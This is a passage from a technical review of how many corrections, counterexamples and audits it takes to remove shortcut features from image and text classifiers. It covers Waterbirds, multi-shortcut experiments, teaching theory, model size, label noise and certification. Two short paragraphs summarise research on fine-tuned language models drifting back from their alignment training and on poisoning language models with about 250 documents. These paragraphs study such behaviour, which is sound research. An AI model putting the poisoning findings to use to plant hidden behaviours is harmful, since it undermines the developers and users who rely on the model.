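The number of pictures people edit also matters. If they randomise the background in only half of the training pictures, the background still agrees with the label 70% of the time and contributes 0.8 points, more than a third of its original weight. Editing every picture is better suited to software than to people, who could make a few hundred edits but probably not several thousand for each shortcut.

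### Two, four and eight shortcuts in real networks

Alavi tested the rule on the version of Waterbirds with a background and a watermark. The background agreed with the label 95% of the time and the watermark 90%. Covering only the watermark raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 85.8%, covering only the background raised it to 93.4%, and covering both raised it to 98.2%.

The Whac-A-Mole effect was small. Covering the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was wrong, and covering the watermark lowered it from 91.9% to 86.2% on those where only the background was wrong. The pretrained network recognised the birds well, so either correction alone left fairly few errors.

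The network trained from scratch on cats and dogs had no such advantage. In log-odds, the animal (73%) contributes 1.0 and each of the four shortcuts (95%) contributes 2.9, so even one uncovered shortcut outweighs the animal. The theory therefore predicts that covering three of the four will not fix the worst group.

The results were close to this prediction. Covering all four shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from 0.0% to 70.9%. Covering the patch, the border and the grating but not the tint raised it to only 20.5% or 27.4%, depending on how long and how strictly the network was trained to fit its examples. Most of the improvement came when the last shortcut was covered. Someone who covered only three and looked only at worst-group accuracy might have concluded that the corrections hardly worked.

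Alavi also compared all 16 possible sets of covered shortcuts, using every combination of right and wrong cues. Accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average when a correction covered a shortcut that pointed to the right answer and left uncovered one that pointed to the wrong answer. Of the statistically significant changes, 97.6% were in the predicted direction.

One prediction failed. Covering more shortcuts should have made no difference once every wrong one was covered, but accuracy fell by 8.5 points. The simple version of the rule assumes that the core feature is intact, but in some pictures the network misread the animal and had been getting the right answer from the remaining shortcuts.

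An experiment with eight shortcuts tested whether corrections carry over to shortcuts that nobody has edited. It added a second corner patch, a central dot, a stripe and a checkerboard texture to the original four. Covering the original four did not help with the new ones. In groups where only new shortcuts were wrong, average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3%. Eleven of these 15 groups got significantly worse and none got better. In the other four, only one shortcut was wrong, and the remaining uncovered shortcuts still outweighed it.

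Covering all eight shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy from 0.0% to 68.6%, about as high as with four. The extra shortcuts therefore required more work but did not make full removal impossible. But accuracy on data like the training set fell from 99.9% to 72.6%, because the network could no longer use cues that were much more reliable there than the animal's appearance.

These experiments strongly support the idea that corrections fix only the shortcuts they cover, but they don't show how many human corrections are needed. Software edited every training picture, and the researcher knew the full list of shortcuts. The shortcuts were also independent of one another, which may not be true in ordinary photographs, where city streets, signs and certain kinds of lighting tend to occur together.

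### Finding one cue among many

People have to find a shortcut before they can cover it, and if there is only one, a halving test finds it quickly. Suppose a network misuses one of 1,024 possible cues. A tester takes a picture the network classifies correctly and changes half of the cues so that they point to the other label. If the network's answer changes, the shortcut is among the changed cues; otherwise, it is among the rest. Each test halves the list, so ten tests find the shortcut. If five cues could each change the answer alone, repeating the procedure to find them all would take about 50 tests.

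This method fails when cues are redundant. Suppose the bird contributes 2 points and eight cues contribute 1 point each, so the right answer scores 10 when they all agree. Reversing any four cues gives 2 + 4 − 4 = 2, so the answer stays right whichever half the tester reverses. The tester would conclude that neither half contains a shortcut, even though reversing all eight gives 2 − 8 = −6 and the wrong answer.

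Testing one cue at a time has the same weakness if the tester checks only whether the answer changes. In Alavi's network with eight shortcuts, randomising any one of them changed at most 1.3% of the answers. A search based on changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs and stopped. A tester relying on that search would have reported the model as free of shortcuts, although its worst-group accuracy was 0.0%.

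Measuring the score instead of the answer solves this problem. In the example with eight cues, reversing four leaves the answer the same but lowers the score from 10 to 2, which shows that the network uses at least some of them. Alavi's procedure, PEEL, measures how much each kind of edit changes the score and compares this with the change caused by harmless edits, such as mirroring or cropping the picture. It retrains the network on edits of the cues that stand out and tests again. PEEL found all eight shortcuts in every run, within two or three rounds, and raised worst-group accuracy to 71.2%.

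PEEL tests each kind of edit separately, so the number of tests in each round grows with the number of kinds on its list. A score-based halving test would need fewer measurements, but it could miss cues that push the score in opposite directions and cancel out. Software runs PEEL's tests, and the human work is mainly drawing up the list and checking that the edits are sound.

The list of shortcuts may also have to grow between rounds. In another version of the procedure, language and image models propose shortcuts by comparing pictures that are difficult for the network with pictures it classifies confidently. In one run on Waterbirds with a watermark, this version identified only the background at first, and found the watermark after retraining had addressed the background. A person who inspects a model's errors once may also see only its strongest shortcut.

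People may identify a shortcut but be unable to vary it. On UrbanCars, exact swaps of the backgrounds and objects raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 94.1%. When an image generator made the edits, worst-group accuracy reached only 72.0%. On Waterbirds with a watermark, it reached 98.2% with exact swaps and 78.9% with generated edits. The generator rarely damaged the bird or the car, but in tests on three datasets only 14% to 43% of its accepted edits changed the type of background.

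Another option is to vary everything that might matter, without first finding which cues the model uses. Alavi tried this on MultiNLI's sentence pairs with 12 kinds of rewrite, such as adding a negation, changing names or making a sentence longer. After ordinary training, BERT's accuracy was 59.0% on HANS, the test in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. Using all 12 kinds equally raised it to 64.7%, while choosing them based on the model's mistakes raised it to 62.8%. Another method, which added kinds of rewrite one after another, showed a Whac-A-Mole effect in text, with accuracy first falling to 56.6% and then rising to 62.3% as more kinds were added.

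Even 12 kinds of rewrite covered the relevant shortcut poorly. HANS tests pairs in which the second sentence reuses the words of the first without following from it, and at most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were such pairs. A method built around prior knowledge of that one shortcut reached 69.8%. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of language models that learn a task from examples in their prompt, lists the interaction of several shortcuts as a topic for future research and notes that unknown shortcuts make that research harder.

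## How the cost changes with the size of the model

A larger model might need fewer corrections because it has already learned more, or more corrections because it has more ways to go wrong. There is evidence for both, partly because "size" can mean three things. It can mean the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), the amount of pretraining data (the text or pictures a model learns from before anyone trains it for a particular task), or the number of internal features the model can use to produce an answer. The three usually grow together, but a developer can pretrain the same network on more data without adding parameters.

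### Comparisons needed to fix a set of features

The clearest theory concerns the number of features. Kumar (2025), in *The Complexity of Learning Sparse Superposed Features with Feedback*, considers a learner that judges how alike two examples are. A table called the feature matrix says how much each difference between them counts. With two features, the squared distance between two pictures is

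a × (difference in bird)² + 2b × (difference in bird) × (difference in background) + c × (difference in background)².

A person or a language model teaches the matrix to a learner through comparisons. Each comparison marks one example as closer to a second than to a third, or as equally close to both. The learner then picks at random among the matrices that fit all the comparisons.

This learner ignores the background only if b and c are zero. A teacher who can construct the cases can achieve this with one comparison, by stating that two pictures of the same bird on different backgrounds are as close as two identical pictures. This makes c zero, and b must then be zero too, because otherwise some pair of pictures would have a negative squared distance. The remaining number, a, only sets the scale.

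In general, let p be the number of features and r the rank of the matrix, which is the number of independent combinations of features that count. If the teacher constructs the cases, the number of comparisons is about

r(r + 1)/2 + p − r + 1.

If the teacher has to use examples drawn at random, it is about

p(p + 1)/2 − 1.

The second formula gives a larger value because a symmetric table for p features contains p(p + 1)/2 separate numbers, and random examples have to determine all of them except the overall scale.

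| Features (p) | Rank (r) | Comparisons, constructed cases | Comparisons, sampled cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 111 | 5,049 |
| 200 | 5 | 211 | 20,099 |
| 4,096 | 5 | 4,107 | 8,390,655 |
| 4,096 | 512 | 134,913 | 8,390,655 |

Doubling the features from 100 to 200 roughly doubles the first count and quadruples the second. The formulas are reliable only for how fast the counts grow. For example, Kumar's theorem for constructed cases ends in −1 where the formula above ends in +1, which would make the first count 109 instead of 111.

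The last row matches a real case, in which Kumar took 4,096 features that a sparse autoencoder had found in ChessGPT, a language model for chess. A program that already knew the feature matrix supplied the comparisons. With 134,912 constructed comparisons, the learner's matrix had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one. With randomly sampled examples that each contained only a few features, the correlation was 0.72 after a million comparisons and 0.96 after four million.

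Teaching a whole matrix to a learner with no preferences takes many more comparisons than removing one shortcut. When the teacher constructs the cases, ruling out each irrelevant direction takes one comparison, regardless of the number of other features. A teacher who knows that the background is the problem would therefore need as many comparisons in a model with 4,096 features as in one with 100, provided the correction doesn't change the rest of the matrix. A teacher who doesn't know this would have to rule out every irrelevant direction, which would take 95 comparisons in the first row of the table and 4,091 in the third.

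Constructed cases can also lose their advantage if they have to be simple. If each item in a comparison may contain only two features, which is probably easier for a person to judge, Kumar's upper limit is again p(p + 1)/2, whatever the rank.

### Learners that combine their features

Results for teaching kernel learners show a steeper rise. A kernel lets a simple learner work with combinations of features, such as the product of a bird feature and a background feature, without listing them all. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts with a plain perceptron, which adds up weighted features and has a loss only when the total falls on the wrong side of zero.

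Suppose a perceptron should use the bird and give the background a weight of zero. The teacher can do this with three examples, all labelled "waterbird":

- an empty water scene
- an empty land scene
- a waterbird with no background

The first example has no loss only if the background's weight is zero or more, and the second only if it is zero or less, so the weight has to be zero. The third determines the sign of the bird's weight. With d features, the same method takes d + 1 examples: one for each of the d − 1 irrelevant features, to keep its weight from being negative; one that reverses all of those features, to keep their weights from being positive; and one that shows the core feature.

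A perceptron with a polynomial kernel of degree k learns a weight for every product of k features. Under a mild assumption, the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to the number of products.

| Features | Single features | Products of two | Products of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 220 |
| 100 | 100 | 5,050 | 171,700 |
| 2,048 | 2,048 | 2,098,176 | about 1.4 billion |

With a Gaussian kernel, which allows boundaries of almost any shape, no finite set of examples can teach the exact target. A finite set can still bring the learner close to it if the data are smooth enough, and the number of examples needed depends on how close the teacher wants to get.

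Unlike these results, Liu and Zhu's counts for linear learners don't depend on the number of features, because their learners have a penalty that determines whatever the examples don't. The perceptron needs an example for each weight. A fine-tuned network could be closer to the learner with a penalty, because fine-tuning may leave many weights almost unchanged. In that case, adding features wouldn't by itself increase the number of corrections needed to remove a known shortcut.

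### More pretraining, fewer counterexamples

The best evidence that some models need fewer corrections comes from models with different amounts of pretraining. *Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compares the public version of the language model RoBERTa, pretrained on about 30 billion words, with versions the researchers pretrained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words.

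Each model then learned to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every training sentence in the first class had an irregular past-tense verb, such as "slept", and was written in title case. No sentence in the second class had either feature. The model could tell the classes apart by the verb or the capitals, and test sentences with only one of the two showed which it used. The researchers built 20 such tasks from four grammatical features and five superficial ones, such as the length of the sentence or whether it contained "the", and treated the grammatical feature as the core feature.

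They then replaced 10, 30 or 100 of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples. The table shows roughly how many counterexamples it took, across all the tasks, for the models to begin relying more on the grammatical feature than on the shortcut.

| Words of pretraining | Counterexamples per 10,000 training sentences |
|---|---|
| 1 million | more than 100 |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
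| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| about 30 billion | already divided between the two with none |

The number of counterexamples needed varied between tasks. With irregular verbs and title case, the public model needed 10, the models trained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 100, and the model trained on 1 million words never came to rely on the verb. Most models ignored sentence length without any counterexamples. The count for one shortcut is therefore a poor predictor of the count for another, even in the same model.

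Warstadt and colleagues also trained each model on tasks in which only one feature predicted the class. Most models scored almost perfectly, even with little pretraining, although those pretrained on less than 100 million words struggled with two of the grammatical features. Most models could therefore recognise the core feature, and further pretraining mainly made them more likely to use it. This adds to the earlier finding that the number of counterexamples needed depends on how easily a model can extract each feature.

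The experiment can't fully separate the effect of pretraining data from that of parameter count. The researchers used smaller networks for the smaller collections of text, to keep them from memorising it, and the public model was as large as any of the others. The counterexamples were in the training set from the start, so the counts show how many it takes to prevent a shortcut rather than remove one already learned.

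Work on deliberate attacks comes closer to isolating the effect of the number of parameters. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters on tasks such as detecting spam. An attacker then added a short string of tokens to the input that made the model give the wrong answer, without changing what the right answer was. The researchers trained the models on these attacked examples, 1,000 per round. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach the same level of resistance, but more computation.

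For someone who pays people to write or label corrections, the saving in examples matters more than the extra computation. But software generated new attacks against each model, so the training didn't target one fixed cue, as correcting for a background would. Before this training, a larger model also wasn't reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, attacks succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

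### When a larger network memorises its corrections

A large network can also fit counterexamples without learning anything general from them. Sagawa and colleagues showed this with reweighting, which makes every group count equally in the loss. On Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land then counts 62 times as much as each of the 3,498 landbirds on land.

On CelebA, the narrowest version of a small image network reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.4%, while versions wide enough to fit every training picture fell below 40%. On Waterbirds, the image network stayed fixed, and a simple classifier used between 1 and 10,000 random combinations of its features. Worst-group accuracy peaked at 73.4% with 90 combinations, and classifiers large enough to fit every training picture reached at most 57.6%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets.

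Reweighting stops working because a model that fits every picture by a wide margin has almost no loss left to reweight. In the linear case, Sagawa and colleagues show that such a model reaches the same solution with or without the extra weight on rare groups. That solution is the one that memorises the fewest pictures.

Discarding common pictures can stop the model from relying on the background. If the bird features are wrong on 10% of pictures, a model that uses the bird has to memorise about 480 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training pictures, while one that uses the background has to memorise 240, so training favours the background. With only 56 pictures from each group, or 224 in all, using the bird leaves about 22 to memorise and using the background leaves 112, so training favours the bird.

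The experiments showed the same reversal. With balanced subsets, worst-group accuracy rose with model size on both datasets. A large network trained on 3.4% of the CelebA pictures reached 84.9%, about 10 points more than the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. The rare pictures were the same in both cases, so the harm from size came from how training used the corrections, not from a shortage of them.

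The harm also seems smaller in pretrained networks. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under ordinary training, without reweighting, larger pretrained models consistently did better on the worst groups of Waterbirds and MultiNLI. Larger models trained from random weights did no worse than smaller ones. These findings are compatible with the earlier result because that result concerned reweighted training, as *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* also notes.

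LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, found that the effect of model size depends on how researchers balance the classes, even when they don't balance the groups. They fine-tuned six sizes of an image network and five sizes of BERT, from 3.4 million to 101 million parameters. With a suitable balancing method, larger models often had much better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 points in models that fitted every training example and up to 40 points in models that didn't. With no balancing or an unsuitable method, worst-group accuracy stayed the same or fell as models got larger, and it fell most on CivilComments.

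The suitable method depends on whether the rare group belongs to the larger or smaller class. Waterbirds has 3.3 landbirds for every waterbird, so cutting the landbirds down to the same number leaves only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water, which are the counterexamples in that class. On CelebA, the rare group, blond men, belongs to the smaller class, so the same procedure keeps all of its pictures. Showing the smaller class more often avoids discarding anything, but on CelebA and CivilComments it made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training, probably because the network memorised the few rare examples that were repeated.

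On Waterbirds, LaBonte and colleagues got the best results by discarding some of the larger class and showing the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. With this method, worst-group accuracy rose from 69.2% with 3.4 million parameters to 81.1% with 88 million, according to *Group Robustness Under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a thesis that draws on the same experiments. Increasing the model's size without balancing the classes could lower worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points.

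All these studies hold the data fixed and measure accuracy, so they don't show how many corrections a model of each size needs. If a larger model does better with the same 240 counterexamples, it would presumably need fewer to match the smaller model's accuracy, but how many fewer can't be determined from these results.

### The pull of pretraining

Pretraining may also make corrections easier to undo. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that a fine-tuned model tends to drift back towards its pretrained behaviour, much as a stretched spring returns to its old length. They call this elasticity. Their theory treats training as data compression, in which a model of limited size does best overall by favouring its largest dataset. When a small new dataset disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens roughly in inverse proportion to that dataset's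 size:

change in fit ∝ 1 / (size of the dataset).

If the pretraining data are 1,000 times as large as the set of corrections, the model's fit to the corrections worsens about 1,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. Taken literally, this means ten times as much pretraining data would require ten times as many corrections to keep the same balance. Ji and colleagues don't claim this, and they leave the amount of data needed as a question for future work.

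Researchers first trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of negative reviews or unsafe answers. Models given more examples in the first stage did better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up lower after the second. Adding more corrections may therefore not make their effect last.

The reversal also depended on size. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones lost the trained behaviour faster at first and then more slowly. More pretraining had the same effect on TinyLlama, a small language model whose developers saved copies after 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. These copies have the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference between them.

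The Qwen result may also have arisen because larger models learn from fewer examples in either direction, as they did when Howe and colleagues trained them to resist attacks. The second stage trained the models to do the opposite of what they had learned, rather than leaving them to drift. Any score falls more slowly as it nears its minimum, which could also explain the later slowdown that Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were already close to their pretrained state.

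*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the account from whole datasets to single examples. It argues that a model reverts most when trained on examples whose answers differ sharply from the corrected model's own. If so, how well a correction lasts depends on the content of later training as well as the amount.

A strong pull towards pretrained behaviour would restore a shortcut the model learned in pretraining, such as the preference for texture that networks learn from ImageNet, but it need not restore one learned during fine-tuning. The networks in the Waterbirds experiments learned to rely on the background during fine-tuning, and their ImageNet features were already good enough to classify most of the birds. In the RoBERTa experiments, more pretraining strengthened the preference for the core feature, so a model that drifted back towards its pretrained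 state might rely on the shortcut less.

### Similar counts at different sizes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) report that about 250 documents were enough to teach language models an unwanted behaviour, whether the models had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. This result is about teaching a behaviour, so the number of corrections needed to remove one may still depend on model size.

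The closest comparison of shortcut removal across model sizes is the experiment with misleading hints by He and colleagues. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same 1,000 questions cut the rate at which hints misled the model to below 6% for both a 4-billion-parameter model and a 20-billion-parameter model. These results can't show how the number of corrections needed changes with size, because the two models come from different families and the experiment tested only one number of corrections.

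The same study suggests that the kind of correction matters more for some models than for others. In one method, the model produced four answers to each question and received a reward of 1 for the right answer and −1 for the one in the hint. This reduced the rate to 6.6% in the larger model but left it at 74.8% in the smaller one. When the smaller model was first fine-tuned on correct answers, the same method brought its rate down to 1.3%. He and colleagues explain that a model must sometimes give good answers before rewards can reinforce them. Corrections that only score answers may therefore fail in a model that rarely produces a good one, but supplying the answer still works.

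No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to plot the number of corrections needed to remove a shortcut against model size. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) plots success against the number and variety of training examples. A network trained in the ordinary way on 500 coloured digits was 13 points less accurate than one trained on grey digits, where colour could not mislead it. With 2,000 examples, the gap was 3 points. Similar curves for models of several sizes would show whether larger ones need fewer examples.

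The Pythia models would suit an experiment on how model size affects the number of corrections needed. They come in ten sizes, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and their developers pretrained all of them on the same 300 billion or so tokens. Researchers could teach each model the same shortcut and count how many corrections it took to reach the same worst-group accuracy. Repeating this with copies saved earlier in pretraining would separate the effect of more data from the effect of more parameters.

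## Mistaken corrections and checking that the shortcut is gone

Both people and software make mistakes when they correct a model, and showing that a shortcut is gone can take far more examples than removing it. Most of the counts so far are based on the assumption that every correction is right and that someone can tell when the work is finished.

### Edits that change the right answer

Suppose editing software is meant to replace the background behind a gull but also turns the gull into a sparrow. If a checker accepts the picture with its old label, "waterbird", the picture teaches the model that the bird doesn't matter to the label. Alavi calls this a false accept and works out how many there can be before a correction stops working.

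The calculation uses the model from the section on several shortcuts, in which each uncovered feature contributes its log-odds to the score. Suppose the bird agrees with the label in a share p of the pictures, and a share d of the accepted edits are false accepts. After editing, the bird agrees with the label in only

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p − d(2p − 1)

of the pictures. The model classifies the worst group correctly only if the bird's log-odds exceed R, the summed log-odds of the uncovered shortcuts. The bird's share therefore has to stay above s(R) = 1/(1 + e^(−R)), the share whose log-odds are R. Solving for d gives the limit

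d* = (p − s(R)) / (2p − 1).

The table applies it to the earlier example, in which the bird agrees with the label 95% of the time.

| Covered shortcuts | Uncovered shortcuts (agreement with label) | Limit on false accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Background and tint | Watermark (85%), border (75%) | 0.6% |
| Background and watermark | Border (75%), tint (60%) | 15% |
| Background, watermark and border | Tint (60%) | 39% |
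| All four | None | 50% |

In the first row, the bird barely outweighs the remaining shortcuts, so about one false accept in 160 edits makes the worst group fail. If the corrections cover more shortcuts than necessary, a few mistaken ones are therefore less likely to cause this failure.

This limit assumes equal numbers of each label. In Alavi's version of Waterbirds with a watermark, only 21% of the birds are waterbirds, which makes the model lean towards "landbird". Alavi had predicted limits of 10% with only the background covered and 50% with both shortcuts covered. The experiment contradicted both predictions:

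| False accepts | Worst-group accuracy, background covered | Worst-group accuracy, both covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.4% | 98.2% |
| 5% | 63.4% | 96.8% |
| 10% | 45.7% | 85.9% |
| 20% | 16.5% | 78.9% |

Adding the imbalance to the formula lowers the limits to 3% and 21%, which fit the results much better. But Alavi made this change after seeing the results, so the results aren't an independent test of the new formula.

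The 78.9% in the last row is misleading because by then the model classified every bird as a landbird, and 78.9% of the birds were landbirds. Each group in this experiment contains both kinds of bird. If the groups had separated them, as in the original Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy would have been 0%.

The training method made the damage worse because an extra loss penalized the network for giving different answers to the original picture and the edited one. A false accept therefore pushed the network to treat a gull and a sparrow alike. Without that loss, worst-group accuracy with 10% false accepts and both shortcuts covered was 96.9% instead of 85.9%.

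Mistaken corrections can do much more harm to a model trained until it fits every example. In a simulation with a linear classifier and 1,000 noiseless examples, a single false accept reduced worst-group accuracy to zero as soon as the classifier fitted it, after 873 training steps. To see why, suppose the watermark is uncovered and always matches the label in training. The false accept is then a sparrow with a waterbird's watermark and the label "waterbird". The worst group contains sparrows with the same watermark and the label "landbird". A model that ignores the background can't tell these pictures apart, so if it fits the false accept, it gets the worst group wrong.

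A penalty on large weights helped the classifier tolerate false accepts, up to 5 per 1,000 examples with a moderate penalty and up to 30 with one ten times as strong. A real counterexample to the watermark in the training set would also have restored some of the classifier's weight on the bird.

Deep networks mostly degraded more gradually. In the experiment on cats and dogs, 30% false accepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 73.3% to 54.7% when Alavi covered all four shortcuts. But when Alavi covered only three and trained the network to fit every example, just 2% false accepts lowered it from 27.4% to 15.5%.

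Software doesn't always catch these mistakes. Alavi trained a network to produce edits that changed a classifier's answers, and used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, to reject bad edits. On the bird pictures, CLIP accepted 92% of the edits that had altered the bird. CLIP itself also relied on the background and watermark, and its worst-group accuracy was 73.6%.

Checking a small sample of edits worked better. Alavi audited 50 accepted edits of each kind. One kind pasted in the wrong bird, and all 50 of its sampled edits were bad, so Alavi discarded it. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

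### Wrong labels

Ordinary labels can also be wrong, and some methods that need few labels are very sensitive to this. In Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, the researchers took networks trained on correct labels and refitted the last layer on data in which they had flipped some labels at random. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds:

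| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced groups | 92.3% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 78.1% |
| Pictures the network got wrong | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| The same, after repairing labels | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |

The second row uses a version of LaBonte and colleagues' method that selects the network's errors instead of its disagreements with an earlier copy. Suppose the network classifies 540 of 600 pictures correctly, and 10% of the labels are wrong. About 54 of its correct answers will look like errors, and about 6 of its 60 real errors will look correct, so half of the 108 apparent errors are wrong labels. The method keeps the pictures with the highest loss. These tend to be ordinary pictures with wrong labels, because the network is most confident about ordinary pictures. Refitting on them teaches the network to give wrong answers.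 Choosing errors to correct can greatly reduce the number of labels needed, but it also concentrates the labelling mistakes.

Stromberg and colleagues repair the labels by giving each picture the most common label among pictures with similar features in the network. If 10% of labels are wrong at random and a picture's 11 neighbours all show the same kind of bird, most of those neighbours' labels would be wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. The repair works less well when mistakes cluster, as they might if people keep confusing two similar species. It can also spread wrong labels when a picture's neighbours belong to the other class, which the researchers suspect happened with coloured digits.

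A small set of corrections is vulnerable to mistakes of any kind. The smallest set in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments had about 60 pictures, including only 7 waterbirds on land. If each label had a 10% chance of being wrong, all 7 of those labels would be right only 48% of the time.

### Real people and simulated ones

*Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* (Göpfert, Kuhl and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of human teachers described here, with 800 participants recruited online. After one practice map, each participant saw 12 maps divided into three colours and taught a simple program where the boundaries lay by clicking on up to eight points per map. After every click, the participant saw the program's current boundaries and accuracy.

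Half of the participants taught a nearest-neighbour learner, which gives each point on a map the colour of the closest example. Those who could see their earlier clicks did no better than random clicking on the first map but beat it on all the others. The other half taught a decision tree, which divides the map using if-then rules. They did better than random clicking overall, but their advantage did not grow significantly with practice when they could see their earlier clicks.

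Seeing the earlier clicks helped with both learners. When Göpfert and colleagues hid them, people teaching the nearest-neighbour learner did not clearly beat random clicking until the seventh map. This suggests that people choose better examples when they can see how the learner uses them. Showing people how a large network uses its examples is much harder. The task was also easier than correcting a shortcut. Participants could see the whole correct map, and the software supplied the correct colour for every click, so they couldn't give a wrong label.

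Many of the other counts in the earlier sections come from programs or existing labels.

| Source of the feedback | Studies |
|---|---|
| People choosing or ordering examples | Khan and colleagues; Cakmak and Thomaz; Göpfert and colleagues |
| People editing text or judging features | Kaushik and colleagues; Neuhaus and colleagues; Wong and colleagues |
| Labels already in a dataset | Kirichenko and colleagues; Nguyen and colleagues; LaBonte and colleagues |
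| Dataset labels with random errors added | Stromberg and colleagues |
| Programs | de Haan and colleagues; Kumar; Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues; Alavi |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues simulated the preferences for reward repair because so many expert judgements would have cost too much. Their program made mistakes mainly in close comparisons. It chose the better run with probability 1/(1 + e^(−difference)), which is 73% when the runs differ by 1 point and 99% when they differ by 5. A person would have to compare whole runs, which have 5,760 steps each in the insulin task. People might also overlook the same problem every time, and collecting more preferences would not average out that error.

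### How many clean tests are enough

Suppose a corrected model still fails in a share f of the cases a tester might draw. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1%, the chance of 299 passes is 0.99²⁹⁹, or 4.95%. After 299 passes and no failures, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. In general, n clean tests put the rate below

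1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is roughly 3/n. Fifty clean tests put it below 5.8%, and getting it below 0.1% takes 2,995. A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the 1% limit from 299 to 473.

The same calculation applies to auditing edits. It takes 19 clean audits to show that false accepts are below the 15% limit in the earlier table, so fifty are more than enough. Fifty are too few for the 3% limit in Alavi's Waterbirds experiment, which takes 99, or for the 0.6% limit, which takes 484.

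The tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. A model with 92% worst-group accuracy has almost no chance of classifying 299 pictures from that group correctly, even if all its mistakes come from birds that are hard to recognise. A more useful test is to swap the background and see whether the answer changes. Alavi did this on the original Waterbirds:

| Model | Worst-group accuracy | Answers changed by a background swap |
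|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.1% | 13.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 92.2% | 8.4% |
| Whole network retrained on swapped backgrounds | 94.0% | 1.5% |

Last-layer retraining gave a worst-group accuracy close to the best, but the background still changed the model's answer about two-thirds as often as before. Even the best of the three models would have about a 1% chance of passing 299 swap tests.

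These limits apply only to the kind of case the tester samples, and only if the tests are new. Someone who repairs a model after a failure and repeats the test on the same pictures can no longer use the formula. Testing several shortcuts also takes more tests for each one. To be 95% confident about four shortcuts at once, a tester needs 437 clean tests per shortcut instead of 299.

### What an audited certificate covers

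Alavi combines these checks into a certificate, an upper limit on a model's error rate when someone edits its inputs. A model can get an edited picture wrong only if it already got the original wrong or if the edit changed its answer. The limit therefore adds the two rates:

error on original pictures + (share of answers changed by accepted edits) / (1 − highest plausible share of false accepts).

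The division allows for false accepts, which might make the model look more stable than it is. The certificate also allows for sampling error in both measured rates. It uses the largest result for any kind of edit and holds with 95% confidence overall. Because it combines several estimates, each one has to hold with more than 95% confidence. With two kinds of edit, 50 clean audits therefore put false accepts below 9.1% rather than 5.8%.

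On Waterbirds with a watermark, the certificate's upper limit on the error rate was 7.8% to 8.9%, while the measured rate was 1.6% to 1.8%. Much of the gap comes from the allowances for sampling error, which were 2.7 and 2.9 points even with 2,897 pictures. A model that made no errors would still have had a limit of nearly 6%.

The certificate doesn't cover shortcuts that nobody edited, and it covers only one edit at a time. In one of Alavi's simulations, reversing one shortcut changed 24% of the answers and reversing another changed 19.5%, but reversing both made every answer wrong. The certificate also doesn't limit the error when a shortcut always points to the wrong answer, because an edit that sets the shortcut at random leaves it unchanged about half the time.

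It also assumes that the checker's decision to accept an edit does not depend on what the picture shows. If the checker tends to reject valid edits that would have changed the model's answer, the remaining edits make the model look better than it is. In simulations, rejecting 90% of such edits made the certificate wrong 98% of the time, but rejecting half never made it wrong.

### When no answer changes

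A model can pass hundreds of swap tests because its other shortcuts hide the one under test. This is why a search that counted changed answers found nothing in three of five runs on Alavi's network with eight shortcuts. Of the other two runs, one found all eight shortcuts and one found only the corner patch.

Under the log-odds given earlier for the animal and its shortcuts, the answer changes only if at least five of the eight shortcuts point the wrong way. Running more tests that change one shortcut at a time would mostly confirm that single changes are harmless.

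Measuring changes in the score avoids this problem, but it can produce false alarms. In another experiment, Alavi compared edits to suspected shortcuts with small changes in brightness or blur, using pictures with unusually high or low scores. Almost any large edit to such a picture moves its score. The test therefore flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing one water background with another. It also flagged 9 of 28 edits on models that had already been corrected for them. When Alavi used the placebo edits as the comparison, both numbers fell to zero.

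### A worked budget

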